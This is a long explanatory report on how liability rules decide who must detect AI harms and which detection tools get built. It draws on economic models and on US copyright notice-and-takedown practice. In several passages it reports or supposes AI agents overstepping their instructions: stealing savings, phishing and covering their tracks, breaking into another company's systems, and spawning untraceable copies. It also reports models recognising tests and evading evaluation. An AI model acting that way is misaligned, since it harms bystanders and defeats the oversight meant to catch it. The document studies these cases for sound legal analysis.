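# How the allocation of legal burden shapes which AI safety tools get built

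## How does the law decide who has to detect harm?

Liability law determines who pays when a product, a service or someone's conduct causes harm. It also determines who has a reason to look for harm, since whoever bears the cost of missing it gains from finding it. This need to find harm is the detection burden. For artificial intelligence, it can fall on the developer, the company that trains or substantially modifies a model; the deployer, the organisation or person that uses the system, such as a hospital, a bank or an app maker; or the victim, who may be a user or a stranger with no contract with anyone involved. These parties see different things and can use different tools, so shifting the burden between them should change which tools people build and buy.

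Suppose a furniture shop gives an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own through software and websites) access to its email and accounts, and tells it to bring in more money by the end of the month. The agent finds a stranger's banking password in an old email thread, logs in and transfers her savings to the shop. Nobody at the shop asked it to do this. Legal scholars already use similar hypotheticals. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money.

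The developer could have caught the behaviour before release by running the model through simulated money-making tasks in which other people's passwords were available. The shop could have caught it on the day it happened, with a log of the agent's actions and an alert for any incoming payment that matched no invoice. The stranger could have caught it that evening if her bank sends text messages about large transfers, or three weeks later on her statement. Testing the model protects everyone who deals with it, but only against behaviour that the testers thought to provoke. The shop's log covers only that shop, and the bank's text message arrives after the money has gone.

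*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a harder case, in which an agent told to start a profitable internet business sends phishing emails, steals identities and then covers its tracks. Reasonable care by the user would neither prevent nor detect this. Only a log that the agent cannot edit would help, and the user may not know how to set one up.

An AI agent cannot carry the burden itself because it is not a legal person under current tort law, the law that lets injured people sue for compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay anyone, so responsibility must fall on a human or a company.

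### Five legal levers

The standard of liability is the most familiar way to allocate the burden of detecting harm. With no liability, the developer and the shop lose nothing when the stranger loses her savings, so only she has a financial reason to look for the harm. Negligence makes a firm liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. This should push firms towards tools their competitors already use. Weil expects courts to ask only whether the company applied well-established safety techniques, not whether building such a system was reasonable at all, given how little anyone knew about controlling it.

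Strict liability applies whether or not the firm took reasonable care, so matching its competitors' precautions is no defence. The firm gains from any detection method that costs less than the harm it prevents, including methods nobody else has tried. But strict liability is the exception in American law. Courts apply it to activities such as storing explosives in populated areas, and van der Merwe and colleagues say courts are quite hesitant to extend it to others. Under either standard, the firm has no further incentive to detect harm once damages exceed what it can pay. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof.

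A knowledge trigger delays the duty until a firm knows, or should know, of a harm. If only actual knowledge counts, a firm can comply by having someone read a complaints inbox, which leaves victims to detect the harm. Monitoring can even work against the firm, because each alert may create a new duty. If "should know" counts, a firm that ignored obvious signs is liable too, so it needs to do some monitoring itself. In the furniture case, an actual-knowledge rule would require the developer to act once the stranger complained to it, which she could do only if she had worked out that a developer was involved.

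To win a negligence claim, the stranger generally has to prove a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages, mostly from records that other people hold. Weil notes that in his own case, Rhode Island law as it stood in 2025 would require the victims to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury, which may be impossible. Under strict liability, the stranger would not have to prove that a precaution was missing, but she would still have to link the theft to the agent. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that when a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

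A legislature can shift the burden of proof without changing the standard of liability. If a court may presume fault whenever a firm cannot produce its records, firms will keep records. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act for account holders on other companies' platforms, takes a related approach. It lists failure to maintain required logs among the things an agent's provider should answer for, along with actions outside the agent's authority.

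A safe harbor protects anyone who meets stated conditions from liability. Without one, courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability, so a firm has some reason to do more than the regulation requires. A safe harbor weakens that incentive by giving the firm a strong reason to build what the conditions list and little reason to build anything else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, cautions against a crude safe harbor that grants blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard.

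Finally, a government can order firms to monitor or report. Finance has long had Know Your Customer rules, which tie transactions to identifiable people to help detect money laundering and fraud. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares these rules with what the law would need to connect each AI agent's actions to a responsible human. Unlike the other approaches, an order does not depend on a victim. A regulator can fine a bank for failing to identify its customers even if nobody has lost money. Orders can also affect private lawsuits, since courts often treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

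### Silence and contracts

A legislature that passes no rule about AI has still allocated the burden of detecting harm, mostly to the victim. Even without such a rule, the general duty of reasonable care covers developers and deployers when they cause physical injury or property damage. But victims can only use their right to sue once they have found the harm, traced it and gathered proof. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports on California's lawsuit over an alleged attack by 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It notes that when a laboratory's test agents break into another company's systems, the hacked company pays for the cleanup. The lawsuit may change who pays in the end, but the immediate work still fell to Hugging Face. A technology company can at least monitor its own servers, whereas someone whose identity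 an agent has stolen usually has no comparable way to detect the harm.

Harms that victims don't notice are also missing from the statistics. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that no system yet tracks AI harms, so any reported total is a minimum. The first claim is slightly too strong, since public databases list hundreds of AI incidents, but they include only incidents that somebody noticed.

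Contracts can shift the burden again among the parties who sign them. In *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), Wells Fargo told customers that from November 24, 2026, it may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the full terms make customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents. A customer who withdraws an agent's access must keep evidence of the withdrawal, and remains responsible for what the agent does until the bank has notice. This notice requirement is a knowledge trigger written by a private company. The terms create a need for tools that let customers limit an agent's spending, log its actions and record when they withdrew its access.

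Developers and deployers bargain in the same way over who covers a malfunction, but their agreement does not stop outsiders from suing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes an AI developer's warning to investors that it may face claims over its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". The furniture shop's contract with its software supplier likewise does not bind the stranger, who never saw it, so only the general law can take the burden off her.

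### What each tool needs to know

A party may bear a legal burden without having the information needed to meet it. The table lists the kinds of tool that matter for comparing legal regimes and the information each needs.

| Kind of tool | Information it needs | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model itself; realistic tasks and settings | The developer has the model; deployers know the settings |
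| Matching tool: compares new material with a database of known items | Hashes or fingerprints of the known items; the new material | Victims often supply the known items; the host or deployer sees the new material |
| Classifier: estimates whether unfamiliar material or behaviour is harmful | Live activity; past examples with labels | Whoever runs the service; labels often begin as victims' complaints |
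| Activity log | Instructions, actions and approvals, with times | The deployer, and the developer if the model runs on its servers |
| Provenance marks and detectors: signals of AI origin in a file, and software that looks for them | A mark added at creation, or telltale traces in the output; a way to read them | The developer controls the marking; platforms and the public need the reader |
| Search service for victims | The victim's name, face, works or account details; access to the places where misuse appears | The victim has the details; platforms control access |
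| Forensic investigation | Logs, model versions, network and payment records | Every party holds a piece |

In several rows, each party has only part of the information needed to detect the harm, so a liability rule can place the burden on a party that cannot detect it alone. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reported from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. If a law made the bank pay whenever an agent exceeded its instructions, a better transaction classifier would not be enough, because an unauthorised purchase looks the same to the bank as an authorised one. The bank would need a trustworthy copy of the instruction, and it would presumably refuse agents whose makers did not provide one.

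Developers also have an information problem. Testing before release depends on the model behaving in the test as it would in use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so tests can miss dangerous capabilities. A developer with a heavy detection burden therefore has some reason to keep monitoring its model after release, and it needs data from deployers to do so.

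Activity logs vary in detail. A minimal log might record only that a payment left at 14:02. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a log that traces an auditable chain from the source data through inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effect, with an entry for each handoff between agents. The minimal log is enough to show that the furniture shop received the money. If the stranger's claim against the developer depends on a missing precaution, she needs to know why the agent took the money, which the detailed log might show.

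Forensic investigation depends on the other tools having worked. In a story that Arbel and colleagues set in 2030, a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection, and the assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself and brings in software agents from other companies. Three months later, federal investigators arrive to ask about intrusions into a defence contractor's network. By then some of the software agents no longer exist, and no company claims the agent that authorised the routing. Better investigators would not fix this, because somebody had to keep the identities and logs at the time, and nobody in the story had a reason to.

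### Telling the effect of law from everything else

If a country puts the burden on deployers and most of them keep detailed logs two years later, the law may have had little to do with it. Engineers want logs for fixing faults, and business customers may insist on them. A firm might also build safety tools to protect its reputation or to keep advertisers who refuse to appear beside abusive material, and it might build them early because it expects regulation or hopes to forestall it.

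Weil's argument about markets is that users harmed by a system can take their business elsewhere, but strangers can't. A tool that protects only strangers is therefore better evidence of legal pressure than one that protects paying customers, although companies may also protect strangers to avoid bad publicity.

Safety tools sometimes exist before any law requires them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures were voluntary and that a few jurisdictions were only beginning to turn some of them into legal requirements. Such a law may stop firms from abandoning a practice they began without it.

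US banks' reported detection of AI agents seems at odds with one bank's contract terms. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) relayed reports that major US banks were detecting third-party agents in customers' accounts. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cited bank sources who said that some agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. A month later, Wells Fargo declared, in terms quoted by Faisal, that it does "not monitor, screen, or review AI Agent activities". The contract alone would suggest that no detection takes place. Nor does the detection establish that banks have a legal duty to look for agents, since ordinary fraud control could explain it just as well.

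Timing is one of three comparisons that can narrow down why a tool spread. If a law was the cause, the tool should spread after the statute or court ruling, or after a credible threat of either, rather than steadily from years before. Timing alone is weak evidence, because software keeps getting cheaper and firms act in anticipation of legal changes.

Another way to study the law's effect is to compare the same technology under different laws, usually in different jurisdictions. But a large firm may build one system for its strictest market and run it everywhere, which hides the effect. Sometimes different rules apply within a single firm. In the US, Regulation E caps a customer's loss from unauthorised transfers at $50, but it generally covers personal bank accounts and not business ones. If liability drives monitoring, a bank should watch its personal accounts more closely for rogue agents,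 unless running a single system for both is cheaper.

The last comparison is between firms under the same rule. If every firm has the same immunity but some build elaborate detection and others build none, the immunity cannot explain the difference, which may come from revenue, advertisers or size. If the firms with the most to lose under the rule spend the most on detection, the legal explanation becomes more likely. This pattern would not prove it, because the firms with the most to lose are often the largest, and large firms can afford to spend more on everything.

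## What does economic theory predict about who will build detection tools?

In the 1960s and 1970s, lawyers and economists began to model how liability changes behaviour. Their models predict which safety tools each party would buy under each legal rule, and those predictions can be tested against real cases.

*The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is best known for the idea that losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider" (or "least-cost avoider"), the party who can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. That cost includes whatever harm remains after the precaution, so a cheap tool that prevents almost nothing does not make its owner the least-cost avoider.

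Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. The probability of an accident is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14. Moderate care is best for society because it has the lowest total, although high care would prevent more accidents. With no liability, the injurer takes no care. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for every loss, so they face the same totals and choose moderate care.

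An injurer who spends x on care and faces a probability p(x) of causing harm h will generally minimise x + p(x)h. The injurer will therefore buy a tool if it costs less than the liability it saves. That saving can be much smaller than the harm the tool prevents, since some victims never sue.

A negligence rule can lead to the same choice. In "Liability for Accidents" (*The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, 2008), the required level of care is the level that minimises total costs. An injurer who meets it owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so in Shavell's example an injurer who takes moderate care pays only the 3 that the care costs. But the court has to know which precautions were available and how well they worked.

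Shavell usually assumes that people are rational, care only about expected costs and know how much each precaution reduces the risk. The last assumption fits detection tools badly, because a firm often needs the tool to learn how much harm it is causing and may prefer not to find out.

### A classifier, a monitor and a search service

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 identical deployers use an AI system that causes $10 million of expected harm a year. Half the harm falls on 1,000 victims who each stand to lose $5,000, and half on 100,000 who each stand to lose $50. The developer could run a classifier for $2 million a year that stops 60% of the harm. Each deployer could buy a $30,000 monitor that stops half of the $100,000 of harm at its site. Each victim could buy a $30 search service that prevents a fifth of their loss. Assume for now that none of them bargain with each other.

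| Who bears the loss | Cost of the tool against the loss it saves | What they buy | Spending on tools | Harm left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $2 million against $6 million | The classifier | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Deployers | $30,000 against $50,000 each | 100 monitors | $3 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Victims | $30 against $1,000 for high-stakes victims; $30 against $10 for the rest | 1,000 search subscriptions | $30,000 | $9 million | $9.03 million |

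The developer is the least-cost avoider here. If the law leaves the loss with victims, only those who stand to lose more than $150 will buy the search service, since a fifth of $150 is $30. The other 100,000 victims lose $5 million in total, and none of them looks for the harm. They would all gain by pooling money with the high-stakes victims to fund the classifier, which would cost less than $20 each and save each of them at least $30. But they are strangers to each other and to the developer, and many don't know they are victims.

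The developer's decision also depends on how many victims sue. The classifier pays for itself only if the developer is held liable for at least a third of the harm. Suppose nobody sues over a $50 loss. The developer then expects to pay $5 million in liability, and it still buys the classifier because doing so saves it $3 million. If half the high-stakes victims also fail to trace their loss to the developer, its expected liability falls to $2.5 million. The classifier would then save it only $1.5 million, so it doesn't buy it. A developer can therefore be strictly liable in law and still have no reason to buy the best tool available.

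When several parties can take precautions, one party's tool changes the value of the others' tools. Suppose the deployers are liable, but the developer runs the classifier anyway, perhaps because a regulator requires it. The harm at each site falls from $100,000 to $40,000. A monitor that halves the remaining harm then saves $20,000 but still costs $30,000, so deployers stop buying monitors. This is the right choice overall, because 100 monitors would cost $3 million and prevent only $2 million of harm. The classifier would still be worth running if the monitors came first, because it would prevent $3 million of harm for $2 million. An industry that began with monitors should therefore add the classifier and then stop using the monitors.

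This assumes that the monitor stops half of what reaches it. To be worth buying alongside the classifier, it would have to stop three-quarters. A monitor that used different evidence, such as payment records, might manage that. One built on a similar AI model might stop less than half, because it would tend to miss the same cases as the classifier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that using AI to check AI creates false confidence for this reason.

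The search service is still useful after the classifier, because it costs $30 and saves a high-stakes victim $400 of the $2,000 they now stand to lose. The cheapest arrangement is the classifier plus 1,000 search subscriptions, at a total of $5.63 million. Negligence produces this arrangement because the developer runs the classifier to meet the standard of care, the remaining losses stay with the victims, and those with high stakes buy the service. Under strict liability with full compensation, victims expect to get all their money back, so they have no reason to search. Strict liability can still produce the same result if courts reduce the damages of victims who failed to take reasonable care themselves.

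### When the harm is more than the developer can pay

Now suppose the $10 million of expected harm is a 1% chance each year of a $1 billion disaster, and the developer can pay at most $100 million. Its expected liability is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. If the classifier cuts the probability of disaster by 60%, to 0.4%, it saves the developer $600,000 in expected liability but costs $2 million. The developer does not buy it, even though it would prevent $6 million of expected harm. If the classifier instead reduced the size of the disaster to $400 million but not its probability, it would save the developer nothing, because a $400 million disaster would still bankrupt it.

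The classifier would be worth buying only if the developer could pay at least about $333 million in damages. Moving the liability to deployers would probably weaken the incentive to buy safety tools further. If the disaster is equally likely to start at any of the 100 sites, a monitor that halves the risk at one site is worth $30,000 only to a deployer that can pay at least $600 million.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) argues that this judgment-proof problem is one reason the leading AI companies underinvest in safety. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and Friedman doubts that any AI firm could pay for a larger catastrophe on its own. He proposes that when one firm cannot pay in full, the other firms in the industry should cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each one is.

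In the example, this would leave the developer's incentive unchanged, since the developer would still save only $600,000. But the other firms would owe $900 million after a disaster, and the classifier would save them $5.4 million a year in expected payments. They would gain by paying for it themselves or by pressing the developer to run it. Friedman expects firms under such a regime to monitor each other, agree on outside audits and share safety tools that no single firm could sell at a profit. He acknowledges that the regime would achieve little if courts rarely found firms liable.

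### Checking for hallucinations

The models so far assume that everyone knows how well each tool works. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) drops that assumption. Its model has a developer and an expert, such as a doctor, who uses the developer's AI system. The doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one, such as surgery, which benefits her but may harm the patient. The AI system advises her on whether the risky treatment will turn out well. If the system hallucinates, its advice is no better than a coin toss.

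The developer can pay to make hallucinations rarer. The doctor knows the system's price and the general state of the technology, but she cannot see how much this developer spent on accuracy. She can check the advice at a cost, but this exposes only some hallucinations. If a patient is harmed, her reputation suffers no matter who pays the damages.

If the doctor is liable, she makes efficient decisions about checking and treatment because she bears the whole cost of her mistakes. She checks only when the system is neither too poor nor too good. If it is poor, she chooses the safe treatment regardless of its output, and if it is very good, checking costs more than it saves. With De Chiara and colleagues' illustrative numbers, she checks when the system is free of hallucinations between about 14% and 89% of the time. If checking cost five times as much, that range would shrink to between 28%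 and 53%. The cost of checking matters because human time, Catalini and colleagues argue, limits how much AI output people can verify, even as the output gets cheaper to produce. If they are right, firms may find it profitable to deploy systems that nobody has checked.

The serious drawback of deployer liability in this model is that the developer spends nothing on accuracy. The doctor won't pay extra for an improvement she cannot see, and the developer owes nothing when a patient is harmed. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor has less reason to check. A doctor with little reputation at stake stops checking altogether, while one with a lot at stake may check too much, relying on the system in cases where a liable doctor would have chosen the safe treatment without it.

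De Chiara and colleagues find that deployer liability can produce more value overall than developer liability only when checking is worthwhile and the technology is moderately reliable. In their illustration, developer liability becomes better above a reliability of roughly 65%, because the accuracy it adds is then worth more than the checking that is lost. The better rule can therefore change as the technology improves. For low-risk decisions, where the doctor would follow favourable advice without checking under either rule, developer liability is always better.

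Better checking tools can also make the AI system itself worse because, as with the monitors and the classifier, one party's tool weakens the other's reason to invest. In the same illustration, a check catches 80% of hallucinations, so a developer that expects doctors to check saves only a fifth as much in liability from each improvement in accuracy as it would if they didn't check.

If doctors could observe how accurate an AI system is, making them liable would be enough to get them to check its output and to get developers to invest in accuracy, because doctors would pay more for a better system. Trustworthy test results could therefore partly replace developer liability, so one would expect liable deployers to demand independent testing.

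The model also covers a compromise in which the developer pays only if the doctor checked. Under this rule, doctors check too much, sometimes only to shift the liability to the developer. A court must also be able to verify that the check took place. Such a law would probably create a market for software that documents human review, whether or not the review catches anything.

De Chiara and colleagues assume that there is a single developer, that the parties can always pay, and that no contract depends on whether harm occurs. In their model, the patient never has to discover, trace or prove the harm, so the model cannot be used to predict which tools victims would buy.

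### Why a safe harbor weakens filters

Under the safe harbor in US copyright law, an online platform avoids liability if it promptly removes infringing material when the copyright owner reports it. *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024) models how this rule affects the platform's incentive to build a filter. In the model, the platform first chooses how strict to make its filter. A stricter filter blocks more infringing uploads but also more lawful ones, such as parodies and quotations, and every blocked upload costs the platform advertising revenue. The copyright owner then searches the site and reports some of the infringing material that got through.

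The platform removes whatever the owner reports, because removal is cheaper than paying damages. A filter saves the platform only the cost of processing those reports. In the basic model, all the harm comes from infringements that nobody finds, but these cost the platform nothing and even earn it advertising revenue. The platform therefore tends to build too weak a filter, or none.

This is why De Chiara and colleagues would lift the safe harbor even for platforms that remove material on notice. A platform would pay the state each time a notice proved correct. Leaving aside the interests of users and uploaders, the right payment is H(1 − η)/η, where H is the harm from one undetected infringement and η is the share of infringements that the owner finds. If H is $1,000 and the owner finds one in four, the payment is $3,000, because for each infringement found there are three that nobody found.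 The full formula also counts what users and uploaders lose when a filter blocks material, which usually makes the payment smaller.

De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, in *The Economics of Online Copyright*, pair this with a penalty for copyright owners whose notices a court rejects. Unless notices are accurate, a regulator can learn little about a filter's quality from the number that succeed. Owners often search with automated systems that cannot reliably recognise lawful uses. If a platform faces heavy damages for contesting a notice and losing, it will remove everything owners flag, and owners will have no reason to check their claims.

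The two penalties therefore have to rise together. In one illustration, each infringement does $1,000 of harm. If owners pay nothing for a wrongful notice, a platform that contests a notice and loses should pay only about $12. The platform should pay the full $1,000 only if owners pay about $670 when they lose.

In a simulation of the basic model, lifting the safe harbor raises total welfare by 38%. The copyright owner gains, while the platform, its users and its uploaders lose, which suggests that they would oppose the reform. The simulation assumes that owners never send mistaken notices and that users don't care whether material is original.

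Many platforms buy their filters from outside firms. A platform that cannot verify how strict a filter is may have to pay the supplier for each upload that the filter flags. This makes strictness more expensive, so the platform chooses a weaker filter unless the penalty rises. The supplier can also earn more by flagging lawful material. AI deployers who buy monitors from outside firms could face the same problem.

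To set the payment, a regulator has to know how much harm goes undetected. This is hard even for copyright, where owners know their own works and can search for copies with a matching tool. The victim of a fraud by an AI agent may have nothing to search for. If victims found only one case in a hundred, the formula would set the payment at 99 times the harm, which many firms could not afford.

### Passing liability on through prices

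Developers and deployers do business with each other, so the party the law makes liable may not be the one that ends up paying. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. The developer and the firms can all invest in making the model safer, and they bargain over the access fee. In one version, a regulator moves part of a fixed liability from the firms to the developer. The developer charges higher fees to cover its new liability, and safety investment and profits stay the same.

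The classifier example works the same way if deployers can see whether the classifier is running. If the developer is liable, it spends $2 million on the classifier and expects to pay $4 million in damages. It can recover both by charging each of the 100 deployers $60,000. If the deployers are liable, the developer can charge each of them $20,000 for the classifier, and each expects to pay $40,000 in damages. Either way, the developer runs the classifier and each deployer bears $60,000. The deployers are willing to pay for the classifier because relying on monitors would cost each of them $80,000 in equipment and damages.

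The bargain fails if deployers cannot tell whether the classifier is running. The developer could take the $20,000 and run nothing, so the deployers refuse to pay and buy monitors instead. The legal allocation then determines which tool gets built. Tsoy's result differs from the hallucination model of De Chiara and colleagues mainly because Tsoy's firms know how much the developer has invested when they negotiate the fee, whereas the doctor in the hallucination model has to guess.

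Even when everyone can see the investment, the developer may spend too little. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests before it negotiates and then captures only part of the benefit. In the example, deployers would pay at most $40,000 each for the classifier, or $4 million in total, because above that price they would be better off with monitors. If the developer expects to get less than half of that total, it won't build the classifier, because it would not recover the $2 million cost. Making the developer liable would give it a reason to build the classifier before any negotiation.

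Contracts can also move liability directly. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over material generated by its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can act as a commitment to invest in avoiding infringement, an investment customers could not otherwise observe. Other developers try to shift responsibility to users with disclaimers that tell them to verify the output. De Chiara and colleagues cite the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive as an example of rules that stop companies from contracting out of product liability, though developers can still raise their prices under such rules.

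Adding new liability has different effects from moving existing liability between companies. Tsoy finds that new liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If most of the cost is unavoidable, it mainly reduces profits, and investment can fall. Tsoy's model covers similar firms and fairly minor errors, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, and leaves out catastrophes. In the billion-dollar example, the developer would have no reason to raise its fees to cover the $900 million it could never pay.

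Victims who have no dealings with the companies cannot pass a loss back to them through prices. Whether the law places the burden on victims or on companies should therefore affect which tools get built more than how it divides the burden between developers and deployers, at least where the companies can observe each other's precautions and afford the damages.

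## What did copyright's notice-and-takedown rule lead people to build?

In 1998, the US Congress placed most of the burden of detecting online copyright infringement on copyright owners. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) created the notice-and-takedown safe harbor that De Chiara and colleagues modelled. The economic models predict that copyright owners would buy search tools and that hosts would build weak filters or none. That is roughly what happened, except that YouTube built one of the largest matching tools in the world.

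The safe harbor is valuable because American copyright damages can far exceed the harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a copyright owner who wins in court can seek between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Regardless of what the songs were worth, a site liable for wilfully infringing 1,000 of them could owe $150 million.

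### From notice to counter-notice

Suppose a composer finds that a stranger has uploaded her album to a video site. She sends the site a notice in which she identifies the album, lists where each copy is, and states her good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The site must remove the videos "expeditiously", though the statute sets no fixed deadline. It then tells the uploader, who can send a counter-notice swearing that the removal was a mistake. If he does, the site forwards it to the composer and restores the videos after 10 to 14 business days, unless she has gone to court by then.

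Nobody in this procedure has to decide whether the upload was lawful. A site that follows the steps isn't liable to either side, so it has little reason to question a notice. A sender can owe damages for knowingly lying, but not for an honest mistake. The uploader takes a bigger risk, because a counter-notice must include a name and address, which the composer can use in a lawsuit.

Under Section 512, even without a notice, a host also loses its protection if it leaves particular material up when it actually knows the material is infringing, or when it is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. Hosts also lose protection if they profit directly from infringement that they have the right and ability to control.

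To qualify for protection, a service must also adopt and reasonably implement a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. This condition matters most for internet access providers, which carry files without storing them and so have nothing to take down. Under the statute's express terms, protection does not depend on a service monitoring its users or looking for signs of infringement.

This arrangement made more sense with the technology of 1998. Schultz (2020), in *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act at 22*, told a Senate subcommittee that downloading a song over a telephone line then took more than ten minutes, and a film more than a day. An owner who found a copy early could hope to have it removed before it spread. The file-sharing program Napster arrived in 1999, and people began copying the same song from thousands of computers at once.

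### What a host has to know

In 2007, the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion. Schultz, a critic of how courts have read the DMCA, says Viacom showed that YouTube's founders knew about the infringement and worried that reducing it could cut their traffic by up to 80%. In 2010, the trial court accepted that a jury could find that YouTube had welcomed infringing videos, but it ruled for YouTube because general awareness of infringement was not enough without knowledge of specific infringing items.

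The appeals court kept this requirement in 2012 and applied it to both knowledge triggers. A host has actual knowledge if it really believed that a particular video infringed, and red-flag knowledge if it knew facts that would have made that video's infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The court sent the case back because a jury might find that YouTube had known about particular infringing clips. It added that a host cannot deliberately avoid confirming a specific infringement. YouTube won again in the trial court in 2013, and the companies settled the next year.

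A host can thus have no duty to act even if it knows that most of its traffic comes from infringing videos, but examining one video closely may create that duty. A later case against the video site Vimeo made the red-flag trigger even harder to set off. An employee watching a video that contains all of a famous song is not enough, because the employee may not know whether the uploader had a licence. Schultz argues that this gives companies an incentive to avoid learning too much. But the ruling also lets a host's staff watch videos for other reasons, such as removing violent content, without taking on a copyright duty each time.

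The argument for leaving detection to owners is that only they know which works are theirs and whom they have licensed, as Rives (2020) testified for a group representing startups in *Is the DMCA's Notice-and-Takedown System Working in the 21st Century?*. She added that many platforms with millions of items receive very few notices, so forcing them to check everything would be expensive and catch little infringement. But an owner who can recognise her own song still has to find it, and only the host can easily search everything on its site. Section 512 does not require the owner to share reference copies or the host to share access.

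### Bots that send notices

Copyright owners first searched for copies from outside the platforms. Film studios and record labels set up specialist teams and hired enforcement firms, whose software looks for likely copies and sends notices in bulk. Google's search engine, which has a similar safe harbor for its links, handled 250,000 notices in one year about fifteen years ago. In 2025 it processed more than five billion removal requests, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Much of the increase came from a surge in requests by one reporting firm, Link-Busters. Many of the requests were for pages that had never been in Google's index. Sending an extra automated request costs almost nothing, but Google has to process it.

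Copyright owners have to send many notices because each one concerns a particular copy, and a user can upload the same film again an hour later. Schultz cites an industry filing in which Disney reported sending 34,970 notices about a single film to a single site within three months. Small owners face the same repetition with fewer resources. One independent record label hired two part-time workers just to send notices, and they sent 50,000 in about a year. The jazz composer Maria Schneider told Congress that she spent most of her time protecting her work online. A critic of the law chose these examples, so they aren't evidence of how common the problem is, but they do show what a victim without software has to do.

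Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) confidentially surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. They also took a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests that Lumen, a public archive, had received over six months. Most of these requests had gone to Google's web search. The researchers and a team of law graduates checked the sampled requests by hand.

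All the requests in this sample appeared to come from automated systems, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In 4% of requests, the material the sender wanted removed did not match the work the sender claimed to own. At that rate, 4.5 million requests in the archive were fundamentally flawed. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the copy. About 7% involved a possible fair use, the American exception that covers some criticism, parody and quotation. A court might have upheld many of the questionable requests.

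People who searched without software made more mistakes. In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions about their validity. One individual sent 53% of the requests, and all of hers were probably invalid. Roughly 36% of everyone else's were questionable, still a higher share than for the automated web search requests. The main weakness of both samples is that they mostly cover notices to a search engine, which may differ from those that hosts receive. Google helped pay for the research, although Urban and colleagues state that no funder saw the results before publication.

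The interviews showed that services under the same statute had built very different things. Most still received few notices and had people review them. Urban and colleagues call this group "DMCA Classic". Services that received large numbers of automated notices ("DMCA Auto") had automated their own processing in response. A "DMCA Plus" group had gone beyond what the statute required by filtering content, preventing removed files from returning, or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly. DMCA Auto services tended to move into the Plus group as they tried to cope with the volume of notices.

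This drift suggests how a legal burden on victims could indirectly lead to tools for hosts. A filter saves a protected platform only the cost of processing notices. That cost is trivial for a site that receives ten notices a week, but it may justify a filter once copyright owners' bots send millions. Some of the Classic services told the researchers they feared that so many notices would force them to buy automated systems they could not afford.

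### Why YouTube built Content ID

YouTube launched Content ID, its matching tool, in 2007. A copyright owner with access to the tool supplies a reference file, such as a recording or a film, and information about who owns the rights in each country. YouTube turns the file into a digital fingerprint and scans uploaded videos for matches. When it finds one, it blocks the video, leaves it up and records how many people watch it, or leaves it up and sends advertising revenue to the owner, depending on what the owner chose in advance.

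An uploader can dispute a match, but the claimant reviews the dispute first. The claim ends if the claimant releases it or doesn't respond within 30 days. If the claimant upholds the claim and the uploader appeals, the claimant must either release the claim or file a formal removal request. The DMCA's procedure therefore begins only after YouTube's private process has failed to resolve the dispute.

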